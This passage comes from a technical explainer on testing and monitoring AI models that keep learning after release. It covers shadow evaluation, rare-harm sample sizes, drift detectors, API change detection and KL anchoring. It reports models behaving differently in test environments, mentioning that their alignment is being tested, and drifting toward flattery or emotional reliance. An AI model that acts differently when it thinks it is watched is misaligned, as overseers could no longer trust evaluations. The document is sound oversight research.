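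Section 2 described how Composer sometimes behaved differently in fake environments. Real conversations should make this less likely. To measure how much, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with 99–100% of conventional tests. The conventional tests contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions and requests to produce a file called solution.py.

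Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it while working, so the researchers also examined the model's written reasoning. In 26.8% of tests designed to reveal scheming, GPT-5.2 mentioned that someone was testing its alignment. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replayed ones. Any reasoning about how others would oversee or score the model appeared in 62–76% of the alignment tests, 0.12% of real conversations and 0.076% of replayed ones.

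These results are strong evidence that replay removes the usual clues. A model might still learn to recognise replay, particularly if it keeps learning after deployment and trains on the test logs. The second measure also misses anything the model notices but doesn't write down.

### Users who never answer, and tools that must not act

Users don't see the candidate's answers in a shadow test, so they can't react to them. If the candidate asks a clarifying question, the conversation stops there. A shadow test could have detected that Composer was asking more questions, but not whether those questions led to better code. It could also have detected more flattery in the GPT-4o update, if someone had graded for it, but not how the flattery affected users.

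Longer conversations create a related problem. The earlier replies in a stored conversation come from the incumbent, so a habit that builds up over many of the candidate's own replies can't develop. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts. But this problem could explain one of their misses. They forecast that GPT-5.4 would encourage emotional reliance in 10.6 of every 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 32.1. Emotional reliance seems likely to develop over a conversation, though problems with the testing setup could also explain the error.

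If a model learns from reactions to its answers, its shadow copy can't learn as it would in use, because the copy's answers receive no reactions. Shadow evaluation can therefore test what the model has learned so far, but not what it would learn next.

Agents are harder to test because their actions can have effects outside the test. If a support assistant in a shadow test could issue refunds, a customer might receive two. Blocking the refund would prevent this, but the agent's next step depends on what the tool returns. OpenAI's solution is to have another language model invent the tool's response.

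Williams and colleagues tested this kind of simulation on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A third model then saw one real and one simulated session and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

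That is a good result for coding, where a developer can restore the old files and actually run many of the commands. The original session helps less when the candidate takes a different approach from the incumbent, which is also when a test is most useful. The judge was a language model based on GPT-5.4, so a newer candidate might find a difference where it found none.

### How many samples a rare harm needs

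Even a perfectly realistic test can miss a rare harm. In section 1, 149 unchanged samples were enough to rule out a 2% rate of change. The same calculation gives the number $n$ of harmless replies needed to rule out, with 95% confidence, a harm that occurs in a share $p$ of replies or more:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

Ruling out a harm that occurs once in 100,000 replies therefore takes about 300,000 replies in which it never appears. The table also shows the number required at the 1,752nd update, reached after a year of updating every five hours, if the developer spreads the 5% over an unlimited series as in section 3. The last column shows how long the support assistant, which receives 100,000 requests a day, would have to mirror every request to supply the samples for one test.

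| Rate to rule out | Clean samples for one test | Clean samples at the 1,752nd update | Time to collect samples for one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 18,400 | 43 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 184,000 | 7 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1.84 million | 3 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 18.4 million | 30 days |

These sample sizes are minimums. If the grader recognises only 80% of harmful replies, the required sample grows from 300,000 replies to about 375,000. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 would also produce 300 false alarms in 300,000 replies, and people would have to check them all before calling the sample clean.

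Finding a new kind of harm takes more data than ruling out a known one, because the new kind has no grader yet. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice any new misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times. With about 700,000 samples, and allowing for up to ten new kinds, they could expect to find those that occurred in at least one in 35,000 replies. With a reliable grader, about 105,000 samples could be enough to rule out a known harm at the same rate.

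OpenAI says that its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and recommends red-teaming and other targeted tests for rarer harms. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions of the method could oversample conversations that seem likely to go wrong and then correct for the extra sampling. This approach depends on knowing which conversations are risky. If a new ability creates a new danger, old conversations may not trigger it.

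### Consent, and models that won't wait

The developer may not have permission to replay every conversation. OpenAI used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its models. For its main forecasts, it also excluded temporary chats and traffic from enterprise customers, employees, its coding product and its API. It excluded conversations with attached files because of technical limits. A model could pass on the remaining traffic and still have a serious fault in, say, analyzing company documents. Sampling more of that traffic wouldn't reveal the fault, because none of it would come from that kind of use.

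Outside evaluators have even less access. OpenAI acknowledges that laboratories usually can't share private conversations with independent researchers, and its researchers tested WildChat as a public substitute. WildChat contains conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose participants agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. Replaying 100,000 of them gave forecasts that were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Forecasts based on WildChat were right about which of two models would behave better in 63.9% of comparisons, which is better than guessing but not accurate enough to approve an update. If every user has a different model, each person's traffic is also far too small to provide these sample sizes (section 8).

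Time is also a constraint, because the model keeps changing during the test. Over the three days needed to collect 300,000 requests, a five-hour loop would produce 14 more candidates. If the weights changed every ten minutes, the model would go through 432 versions. The developer can freeze one version for the test, but the live model will have changed by the time the test ends. If the developer instead copies each new version into the test, the result is an average over all of them, and a dangerous recent change may barely affect it.

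Restarting the count regularly keeps the result more current. Balachandran tried this with traffic that changed during the test, restarting every 2,000 requests. Restarting cut the share of bounds that missed the true value from 6.3% to 0.01% when the traffic changed gradually, and from 15.6% to 6.5%, slightly above the intended 5%, when it changed in sudden bursts. The same approach could be used on a changing model, but 2,000 samples with no observed harm can only rule out harms more common than about one in 670. For rarer harms, the developer has to keep a version unchanged for longer or accept evidence about a model that users no longer have.

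## Monitors that watch behaviour between tests

Snapshot tests and shadow evaluation both need a version of the model that doesn't change until the results are in. A monitor instead checks the answers users are getting from the model's current weights, so it can cover the time between tests. But by the time an alarm goes off, some users have already received bad answers.

### What can stay fixed while the model learns

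The developer needs to monitor invariants, which are properties of behaviour that must hold in every version of the model. An alarm for every change would be useless, because a model that learns is supposed to change. The table lists five suggested invariants for the support assistant from section 5, which receives 100,000 requests a day.

| Invariant | What the monitor measures | How often | What an alarm triggers |
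|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Share of fixed probe prompts that the model refuses | Hourly | Pause learning and run the full safety suite |
| Permission limits | Tool calls beyond what the operator allows | Every call, before it runs | Block the call, and investigate if blocked calls become more common |
| Output format | Share of structured answers that other software can't read | Every answer | Retry, and return to an earlier snapshot if the rate stays high |
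| Consistency under rewording | Share of questions that get different answers when reworded | Daily | Run a snapshot test |
| Flagged outputs | Share of live answers that a fixed classifier flags | Continuously, on a sample | Have people review the answers, and roll back if they confirm a fault |

Refusal probes take few resources to run and can detect small changes in behaviour. If a model refused all 200 probes at release but now has a 2% chance of complying with each, one run has a 98% chance of catching at least one failure. The set also needs harmless prompts that resemble the dangerous ones, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would pass. The developer must keep the probes out of the training data and regularly reword some of them, or the model may learn to refuse only those exact sentences.

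The rewording check needs a correction for the self-disagreement described in section 5. If the model gives different answers to 5% of questions when the wording stays the same, only disagreement above 5% is evidence that wording matters.

A rise in flagged outputs may come from a change in the requests, as section 5 explained. The developer can check by running the frozen release checkpoint on a sample of the same requests. If the rise appears only in the live model's outputs, learning is the more likely cause. The same comparison works for ordinary behaviour, such as how often a coding agent edits files. That rate fell when Composer learned to ask questions instead.

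Permission limits can be much stricter than the other invariants, because software outside the model can enforce them. In high-volume support, Abbas and colleagues separate generating text from authorising an action. The assistant may draft an explanation of a refund, but a separate check has to approve the refund. A rule that a person must approve any refund above $50 then holds for every version of the model, since new weights can't change the code that enforces it.

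Abbas and colleagues also treat the most severe harms as fixed limits that no gain elsewhere can offset. The same principle makes sense for alarms. If the model starts complying with dangerous requests, higher user satisfaction shouldn't cancel the alarm.

### A detector with a limit on false alarms

For anything measured as a rate, the developer has to decide when a rise is large enough and certain enough to act on. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents a detector for this. It ignores changes that do little harm and limits the chance of a false alarm, however long it runs.

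Before release, the developer grades a sample of answers and computes an upper bound $U$ on the release-time error rate. After release, people grade a random sample of live answers. After $t$ of these, the developer computes a lower bound $L_t$ on the average error rate so far, using an anytime-valid bound so that it is safe to check after every answer. The alarm goes off when

$$L_t > U + \varepsilon,$$

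where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated increase. If $U$ has a chance $\delta_S$ of being too low and the live bound has a chance $\delta_T$ of ever being too high, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\delta_S + \delta_T$. The detector works with any loss that has a minimum and a maximum, so the developer can give serious errors more weight.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested it on a network that recognises handwritten digits. They blurred the images, drew zigzags over them, or shifted and distorted them. They set an alarm for a 10-point rise in errors. Only the shifted images consistently set it off, although they looked the least damaged to a human eye. A detector that reacts to changes in the images themselves could not have told the harmful change from the others.

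### A worked example

Suppose the company grades 2,000 of the support assistant's answers before release and finds 100 errors, or 5%. It allows a 2.5% chance that $U$ is too low. A standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, gives

$$U = 0.05 + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.025)}{2 \times 2000}} \approx 0.080.$$

With a tolerance of two points, the alarm line is at 10.0%.

After release, people grade 500 answers a day. At two minutes each, that is about 17 hours of work. For the live bound, Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give a formula simple enough to calculate by hand. Adapted to errors counted as 0 or 1 and to a lower bound only, it subtracts the following margin from the observed error rate:

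$$w_t = 0.85\sqrt{\frac{\ln\ln(2t) + 0.72\ln(5.2/\delta_T)}{t}}.$$

If the true error rate is 15% from the first day and $\delta_T$ is 2.5%, the alarm goes off only once the margin shrinks below about five points, which takes roughly 1,740 graded answers, or three and a half days.

A fault that appears later takes far longer to detect. Suppose the assistant works well for 60 days, giving the company 30,000 graded answers with a 5% error rate, and then the rate jumps to 15%. Because $L_t$ is a bound on the average since release, the earlier answers keep it low after the jump. The alarm would go off only after about 42,000 more graded answers, which take 84 days to collect.

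The solution is to start a new test every day and raise the alarm when any test does. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a classic result that the average time to a false alarm is then at least $1/\delta$ days, where $\delta$ is the chance that a single test ever raises a false alarm. In the example, the company could set $\delta_T$ to 0.001 and average at least 1,000 days between false alarms, provided that $U$ is correct. The table shows approximate delays with this setting, counted from the day the error rate rises.

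| New error rate | Graded answers before the alarm | Delay | Additional wrong answers to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | No alarm expected | — | 3,000 a day |
| 12% | 15,900 | 32 days | 223,000 |
| 15% | 2,430 | 5 days | 49,000 |
| 20% | 590 | 28 hours | 18,000 |
| 30% | 140 | 7 hours | 7,000 |

The delay depends mostly on how far the new rate is above the alarm line. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) reports that the expected delay of a related detector similarly shrinks as the increase in loss grows.

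At an error rate of 8%, the model is three points worse than at release, which is more than the company tolerates, but the alarm will probably never go off. The company graded too few answers before release to know where the tolerance ends. It can grade more answers or use a tighter bound. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible variance in errors, and a bound that takes the low error rate into account would lower $U$ to about 6% and the alarm line to 8%.

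Tighter live bounds also help. With that alarm line and the betting bound from section 1, detecting a jump to 15% would take about 380 graded answers, less than a day's worth. However, that bound needs a constant error rate, which a learning model doesn't have. For drifting data, Podkopaev and Ramdas use an empirical-Bernstein bound, which allows the rate to change and is still tight when errors are rare.

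### Cumulative sums

The cumulative-sum detector (CUSUM), an older method that E. S. Page published in 1954, can be even faster. The developer chooses an error rate for a healthy model and another for a faulty one, then keeps a running score. Each graded answer adds the logarithm of the ratio of that result's probability under the faulty rate to its probability under the healthy rate. If the score falls below zero, it resets to zero, and if it passes a threshold, the alarm goes off.

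If a healthy model has an error rate of 5% and a faulty one 15%, each error adds $\ln(0.15/0.05) = 1.10$ to the score and each correct answer subtracts 0.11. A healthy model's score falls by about 0.05 per answer on average but can't go below zero, so it stays near zero, and months of good answers don't delay the alarm. A threshold of 13.1 keeps the average time between false alarms above 500,000 answers, or 1,000 days at 500 answers a day. After the error rate jumps to 15%, the score rises by about 0.07 per answer, so the alarm goes off after about 190 answers, or nine hours.

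That speed depends on the healthy and faulty error rates chosen for CUSUM. If users start asking slightly harder questions and the error rate settles at 7%, which is still within the tolerance, CUSUM's false alarms become hundreds of times more frequent, by a standard approximation. Podkopaev and Ramdas' detector doesn't assume either rate, and its guarantee holds for any error rate within the tolerance. A developer could use both, running a quick snapshot test when CUSUM raises an alarm and using the slower detector to justify a rollback.

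Both methods are limited by how fast people can grade answers. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses Podkopaev and Ramdas' method as its benchmark and aims to detect harmful changes sooner while still limiting false alarms.

### Detecting any change for 14 cents a year

Detecting that a model has changed takes much less work than finding out whether it has become worse. Before choosing each token, a language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some providers return the highest of these as logarithms, called log-probabilities. Almost any change to the weights shifts these numbers slightly, even when the answer stays the same.

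In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) use log-probabilities to detect changes in models that other companies host. They send the letter "x", request one token and record the log-probabilities. Because these fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed, they average several samples from each of two periods. They then shuffle the samples between the periods many times and recompute the difference between the averages each time. If the real difference is larger than almost all of the shuffled ones, the model has probably changed.

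*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that works without log-probabilities. It looks for prompts on which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. With randomness set to its minimum, such a prompt produces sometimes one token and sometimes the other, and even a tiny change in the weights can make the model produce the same one every time. The near-ties that complicate shadow evaluation (section 5) are useful here because they are the most sensitive to such changes.

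Both papers compare their methods with model equality testing, which checks whether two sets of longer responses come from the same distribution. The costs in the table are for checking one model every hour for a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Accuracy is the chance that a method gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one, so guessing would get 0.5. The two papers used different sets of models and changes, so small differences between their results mean little.

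| Method | Cost per year | Accuracy | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | $0.14 | 0.92 | 2025 |
| Near-tied prompts | $2.20 | 0.90 | 2026 |
| Model equality testing, improved settings | $67 | 0.88 | 2026 |
| Model equality testing, original settings | $146 | 0.67 | 2025 |
| 100 algebra questions | $332 | 0.88 | 2025 |

The log-probability method could detect one fine-tuning step on one example. LoRA adapters were harder to detect. In one small model, a LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step did.

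The researchers also tried both methods on commercial services. Hourly log-probability checks on 189 endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a model) over more than four months found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected models with openly published weights, which users might expect to stay the same. The near-tied prompts flagged eight lasting changes in 53 endpoints over 23 days. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of the eight, the replacement of a Mistral model with a different, larger one. Most of the others are unconfirmed, so these counts measure how often the detectors raised an alarm, not how often providers changed their models.

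For a model that learns continuously, such a detector would almost always report a change the developer already knew about. It is more useful in a loop like Cursor's, where the weights should stay fixed between releases. A change during a five-hour cycle would mean users were getting something other than the checkpoint that passed the gate. The cause might be a serving fault, like the one at Anthropic described in section 4, which went undetected for weeks. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that providers run the log-probability check on their own systems and investigate further when it raises an alarm, since the check can't distinguish a new model from a new graphics card.

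Outside monitoring also depends on what the provider allows. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach returned log-probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models accessed through the reseller OpenRouter, which blocked the one-token request there. The near-tie method found suitable prompts on 78% of the 131 endpoints tested, although requests to some of them cost more because of additional reasoning tokens.

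### Should the monitor learn too?

Many monitors are themselves models, such as classifiers that flag harmful answers. The developer has to decide whether to update these monitors as the main model learns.

Updating the monitor on the same data as the main model is risky, because both can then learn the same mistake. If users reward flattery, a monitor trained on their ratings will learn to treat flattery as good and stop flagging it just as the main model adopts it. Even a monitor with no classifier can have this problem if its baseline keeps moving. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe this in detectors that look for any departure from a stable stream of data. After a lasting change, the evidence of it can start to shrink, because the changed data become the "new normal". Their own detector avoids this by always comparing the live error rate with the rate at release.

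Chauvin and colleagues also used a moving reference to search for changes in the 189 endpoints. They compared each day's log-probabilities with the previous day's and flagged a change only if the difference was far above that endpoint's recent average. This is a sensible way to find sudden replacements, but if a model changed by the same amount every day, the recent average would include those changes and the rule would never flag them.

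Freezing the monitor creates the opposite problem, because a monitor calibrated on the released version depends on the model not changing (section 1). Pacchiardi and colleagues give the example of a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning. After the model has learned, the monitor may flag inputs that the model now handles correctly, and it may miss new kinds of failure because the reasoning no longer resembles the reasoning the developer calibrated the monitor on. The change in the model can then cause the release tests and the monitor to fail at the same time.

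Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, measured a version of this in image classifiers that keep updating their weights on new, unlabelled images. They extended Podkopaev and Ramdas' detector to a changing model and used the classifier's own uncertainty in place of the missing labels. Uncertain answers are more likely to be wrong, so a rise in them suggests a rise in errors. But a fixed threshold for "uncertain" becomes unreliable as the classifier updates. One popular updating method trains the classifier to be more confident, so fewer answers count as uncertain even if just as many are wrong.

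Their solution is to keep 1,000 labelled images from before deployment and run each updated classifier on them. The results show which uncertainty threshold best separates that version's right answers from its wrong ones, and the monitor then uses that threshold. The labelled images and the definition of an error never change, so the monitor can adjust to each version without learning its mistakes.

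In their tests, the monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps on heavily corrupted images for every updating method they tried, and raised none on normal images. They also set the learning rate so high that the classifier collapsed and gave the same answer for every image. The monitor still raised an alarm soon afterwards, even though it relied on the broken classifier's outputs.

These results are encouraging for a monitor that needs no new labels, but they depend on uncertainty continuing to separate right answers from wrong ones. It failed to do so for methods that update only the classifier's last layer, and the alarm failed under severe corruption until Schirmer and colleagues chose a different signal. Checking whether a signal still works requires new labels. Schirmer and colleagues also warn that the delays might be too long where late detection is harmful. The same signal may not work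 for chat, where a model can be confident while flattering the user.

For a language model, a reasonable compromise is to freeze the monitor between scheduled reviews. At each review, people grade a new sample of live answers, including some that the monitor didn't flag, and measure how many faults it missed. If the monitor is out of date, the developer trains a replacement on the human grades and runs both for a while before switching. Release tests work for each version of the monitor because it doesn't learn after release.

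### A neural network that learned in flight

In the 2000s, NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project flew a modified F-15 with neural networks that kept learning in the air. The networks were meant to help a pilot control an aircraft after damage or a failure. A fixed control law calculated the basic commands, and the networks added corrections to them. Safety software limited how large the corrections could be and how fast they could change. If a network's corrections kept reaching those limits, the software could switch it off and return the aircraft to its conventional controls.

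NASA simulated two failures in flight. In one, a movable surface on the tail locked in place. According to NASA's reports, the networks generally improved the aircraft's response in pitch (nose up and down), but the aircraft also tended to rock from side to side, and the pilots' corrections made the rocking worse. The other failure made the aircraft suddenly less stable in pitch. The networks improved its stability, but they kept changing as long as the pilot kept manoeuvring.

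The limits let NASA try an imperfect learner on a crewed aircraft, but they didn't ensure that what it learned was good. Falling back to the conventional controls was also safer than it would be in a real emergency, because the failures were simulated and the aircraft was undamaged.

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, turns this idea into a general design. It has a complex controller that performs well but can't be fully verified, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a switch between them. Engineers calculate the set of states from which the simple controller can always recover. For a robot balancing a pole, that might be every combination of angle and speed from which the simple controller can bring the pole back upright. The complex controller can issue any command that keeps the system inside that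 set. If its next command could take the system outside, the simple controller takes over.

This also avoids stale monitors. The switch depends on the physics of the pole and the ability of the simple controller, and neither changes when the complex controller learns. Engineers could replace the complex controller every five hours and keep the same switch.

### What language models lack

Software can compare each of the few numbers a flight controller outputs with a limit many times a second, but a language model outputs text. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ possible answers of 100 tokens, and nobody can list which ones are safe. The same sentence about a drug dose may be right for one patient and dangerous for another. No equation describes which conversations the system can still recover from, so a monitor has to estimate the danger with another imperfect model.

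There is also no safe fallback for every request. Refusing is usually a safe response to a dangerous question, but not to a request for first aid instructions. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it in a worse state than if it had finished or never started. The release checkpoint is the closest thing to a simple controller, because the developer has tested it thoroughly and it doesn't learn. But it hasn't been verified, only tested, and it lacks everything the live model has learned since release, perhaps including the fix for a fault that users reported months ago.

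Tool calls are much more like flight commands. A refund has an amount, a recipient and an order number, and ordinary software can check all three against a limit before any money moves. If the check fails, the system can hold the refund until a person reviews it. The hold makes the customer wait, but the company can reverse it. The check works the same way whichever version of the model made the call.

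## Limiting how far an update may change the model

A check on refunds works for every version of a model, but no simple rule can check most of the text a language model produces. A developer can instead limit how much an update may change the model. If the current version passed a full test and the updated version behaves almost identically, most of the test results should still hold. How safe that inference is depends on how the developer measures the change and whether many small changes add up to a large one.

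### Limits on weights and limits on behaviour

The simplest limit is on how far the weights may move. The developer measures this distance and either penalises it during training or caps it. This requires no test data, but weight changes of the same size can have very different effects on behaviour. Scrivens's proof in section 3 depends on a number linking the size of the weight change to its effect on behaviour, and for a language model with 7.6 billion parameters that number was only an estimate.

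A limit on behaviour compares outputs, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the incumbent gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $p_0(y \mid x)$ and the candidate gives it with probability $p_1(y \mid x)$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_1) = \sum_y p_0(y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{p_0(y \mid x)}{p_1(y \mid x)}.$$

The result is zero if both models give every answer the same probability, and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose the incumbent refuses a request 99% of the time, the candidate refuses it 98% of the time, and both otherwise comply. The divergence is then $0.99 \ln(0.99/0.98) + 0.01 \ln(0.01/0.02)$, or about 0.003 nats. Swapping the two models gives a different number, so developers have to specify the direction when they set a limit. They normally average the divergence over a sample of prompts.

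Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared KL divergence with measures of weight change as predictors of forgetting. They trained a small network to classify pictures of clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones, then trained it further on the digits alone. A curve based on the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. Curves based on three measures of weight change explained 34% to 58%. Some large weight changes caused no forgetting, and some small ones caused a lot.

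Shenfeld and colleagues found that, in language models with 3 billion parameters, the KL divergence between the original and updated models explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. They measured the divergence on the new task, so a developer can calculate it without any data from the old tasks. They don't know whether the relationship holds for frontier models.

### A hundred small steps

KL divergences can't simply be added up over a series of updates. Total variation can. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any set of answers, so if it is 0.1, no kind of answer has become more than 10 percentage points more or less likely. Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures:

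$$\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}.$$

An update with a KL divergence of 0.0001 nats therefore has a total variation of at most 0.0071. In the worst case these distances add, so the limit for 100 such updates is $100 \times 0.0071 = 0.71$. A developer who added the KL divergences before converting to total variation would get 0.01 nats and wrongly conclude that the total variation was at most 0.07.

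A model can come close to that worst case. The chance of one kind of answer can rise from 17.5% to 82.5% in 100 steps of 0.0001 nats each. The total variation distance between the first and last versions is then 0.65, and the KL divergence is about 1 nat, a hundred times the sum of the steps. A loop that updates the model every five hours makes 100 updates in 21 days. Updates in random directions would mostly cancel out, but a reward that slightly favours agreeing with the user pushes every update the same way.

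Comparing each candidate with a fixed original, as in section 3, also helps here. In this example, limiting each candidate to 0.01 nats from the original would stop the drift after about ten steps.

### Why an average misses rare harms

Even a single update can do damage while staying within a limit on average change. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 asks for something dangerous, and the incumbent complies with 1% of those prompts. If the candidate behaves exactly as before on everything else, a limit of 0.0001 nats on the average change allows a change of one nat on the dangerous prompts, which is enough to raise compliance from 1% to about 65%.

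Ruling this out requires a limit on the ratio of probabilities, for every prompt and every answer:

$$p_1(y \mid x) \le c\,p_0(y \mid x).$$

Any harm can then become at most $c$ times as common, however rare it was. With $c$ = 1.1, a harm that occurred in 1 in 100,000 replies can rise to at most 1.1 in 100,000.

Ratios multiply over a series of updates, though, so 100 updates with $c$ = 1.1 would allow an answer to become almost 14,000 times as likely. They also multiply over the tokens of an answer. If each token can become 1% more likely, a 500-token answer can become about 145 times as likely. Nobody can check every possible answer, and a sample of ordinary traffic contains few dangerous ones. A limit on average behaviour is therefore useful against ordinary regressions, but the developer still needs refusal probes and red-teaming.

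### Declaring where an update will act

A limit on total disagreement between the old and new models also counts the changes an update is meant to make. A 2% limit would have rejected the update in Section 5 that refiled technology news under business, even if it had changed nothing else. Usama and Qadir solve this with a declared change envelope, a region of inputs where the developer says in advance that the update will change the model's outputs.

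Before training, the developer defines the region, for example as "medical questions". The definition can be a rule, a description that a fixed model applies, or a score with a threshold. The developer then publishes a hash of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the definition. After training, both models answer the same sample of requests, and the tester counts changed decisions outside the region $E$. The rate of these changes is the leakage,

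$$\lambda(E) = P(\text{decision changes} \mid x \notin E).$$

The update earns a certificate when an anytime-valid upper bound on $\lambda$ falls below the tolerance.

The tester doesn't need correct answers for this, because the count only compares one model with the other. Publishing the hash first prevents the developer from defining the region afterward to fit whatever changed. The developer must also report how much of the traffic the region covers, since a region that includes every request has no leakage by definition.

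Such a bound limits the chance of a false pass (see section 1). Usama and Qadir ran experiments on a separate question, whether training can produce an update that passes. Their main models were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and they tested most updates on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions from eleven domains.

Ordinary updates mostly change decisions outside their declared regions. For LoRA adapters for medicine, law and the news-filing policy, only 7–36% of the changed decisions fell inside the declared region. The medical adapter for Qwen changed 22.1% of decisions on medical questions and 9.9% of decisions on other questions. Because more than four-fifths of the questions were not medical, two-thirds of the changes fell outside medicine.

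Outside medicine, 7.7% of the decisions switched between right and wrong, but the adapter raised accuracy by only 1.1 points, so an accuracy test would have missed this change.

The news-filing update leaked for a different reason. Its training questions always listed the topics in the same order, with business as option C and technology as D. The model partly learned to pick the letter C, and more than 80% of its changed decisions outside news moved to C. Shuffling the options during training cut Qwen's leakage from 21.8% to 7.9%, which still exceeds a 2% or 5% limit.

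### What predicts leakage

Usama and Qadir trained 256 variants using adapters, full fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and direct edits of stored facts. They ranked the variants once by leakage and once by average KL divergence from the incumbent outside the declared region. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean the same order.

Updates tend to change close decisions (section 5), and Pinsker's inequality partly explains why. Suppose the incumbent's most probable option leads the runner-up by a probability gap $g$. To reverse their order, an update must move the distribution by a total variation of at least $g/2$, which requires a KL divergence of at least $g^2/2$. If the incumbent gives two options 80% and 20%, the gap is 0.6 and a reversal takes at least 0.18 nats. If it gives them 51% and 49%, 0.0002 nats may be enough.

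Before any formal test, a developer can estimate an upper limit on leakage by calculating the share of prompts in a development sample for which the divergence is large enough to reverse the decision. Of the 99 variants for which this estimate was below 10%, 93 leaked less than 5% on the test questions. Developers can therefore use the estimate to discard bad candidates early with little effort.

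### Anchoring to the incumbent

If leakage follows the KL divergence outside the declared region, the developer can train the model to keep that divergence small. Usama and Qadir call this anchoring. At each training step, the incumbent and the candidate both process a batch of ordinary prompts from outside the region, and the training loss includes a penalty for any difference:

$$\text{loss} = \text{loss on the new task} + \beta \times \text{average KL from the incumbent}.$$

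The prompts need no labels. The table compares several ways of training the news-filing update. The intended change is the percentage-point rise in the share of technology articles that the model files under business. Each cell gives Qwen first and Llama second.

| Training method | Intended change | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA adapter | 82.7 / 83.1 | 21.8% / 30.5% |
| LoRA adapter, anchored | 84.3 / 83.9 | 1.6% / 2.7% |
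| Reinforcement learning, usual KL penalty on the training prompts | 80.3 / 82.7 | 19.7% / 27.3% |
| Same, with a penalty 25 times as strong | 41.7 / 49.6 | 2.1% / 8.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, usual penalty plus anchoring | 84.6 / 83.5 | 1.5% / 2.0% |
| All weights, anchored | 82.7 / 83.9 | 14.4% / 20.2% |
| All weights, anchored, smaller steps and more anchor prompts | 81.9 / 83.5 | 1.6% / 2.9% |

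Anchoring the adapter cut Qwen's leakage from 21.8% to 1.6% without weakening the intended change. Part of that drop came from removing the preference for the letter C. Comparison with the version trained on shuffled options is a fairer measure of anchoring's effect, and there leakage fell from 7.9% to 1.8%.

The stronger KL penalty in the fourth row applies to the training prompts, where the update is supposed to act, so it suppressed half the intended change. When Usama and Qadir repeated that run with a different random seed, the intended change survived but leakage rose to 6.8% and 24.4%.

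Limiting changes to the weights worked no better. Penalizing distance from the incumbent's weights left 6.7% leakage for Qwen's medical adapter, compared with 3.3% under anchoring. Scaling an adapter down to a quarter of its strength brought leakage to 4.4–7.5% but also cut the news-filing change from 83 points to 36–45.

With anchoring, all six medical, legal and news-filing adapters received certificates at a 5% tolerance after 200 to 1,750 requests. They received certificates again after retraining, on questions not used during development. But a 5% tolerance is loose, because an assistant that makes 100,000 decisions a day outside the declared region could change up to 5,000 of them and still pass.

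Anchoring also works only if the prompts have the same format as the traffic the developer wants to protect. Ordinary chat text, for example, barely helped with multiple-choice questions. The training steps must also be small enough for the penalty to take effect, as the last two rows of the table show. No version of Mistral-7B passed reliably, and no update could qualify for a certificate for open-ended chat, for the reasons given in section 5.

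A certificate can hide a fault concentrated in one kind of traffic, just as an average KL limit can. One anchored update, meant to change 400 stored facts, had an overall leakage of 5.3% in Qwen but changed about 90% of the answers about closely related facts. Usama and Qadir recommend a separate certificate for each category of traffic that matters. Refusals are an obvious category to certify separately, since harmless fine-tuning can weaken them (section 8).

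### Adding up leakage over many updates

Usama and Qadir applied four updates in a row, for medicine, law, news filing and edited facts, to see how leakage accumulates. They compared the last version with the original on questions outside all four declared regions. Without anchoring, 19.0% of Qwen's decisions and 41.1% of Llama's had changed, compared with 4.3% and 5.8% with anchoring.

They also prove a limit on this drift. If the latest version decides a case differently from the original, at least one update must have changed that decision. So if $\ell_t$ is the share of all requests that update $t$ changes outside its own region, then after $T$ updates

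$$P(\text{decision differs from the original, outside every region}) \le \ell_1 + \ell_2 + \dots + \ell_T.$$

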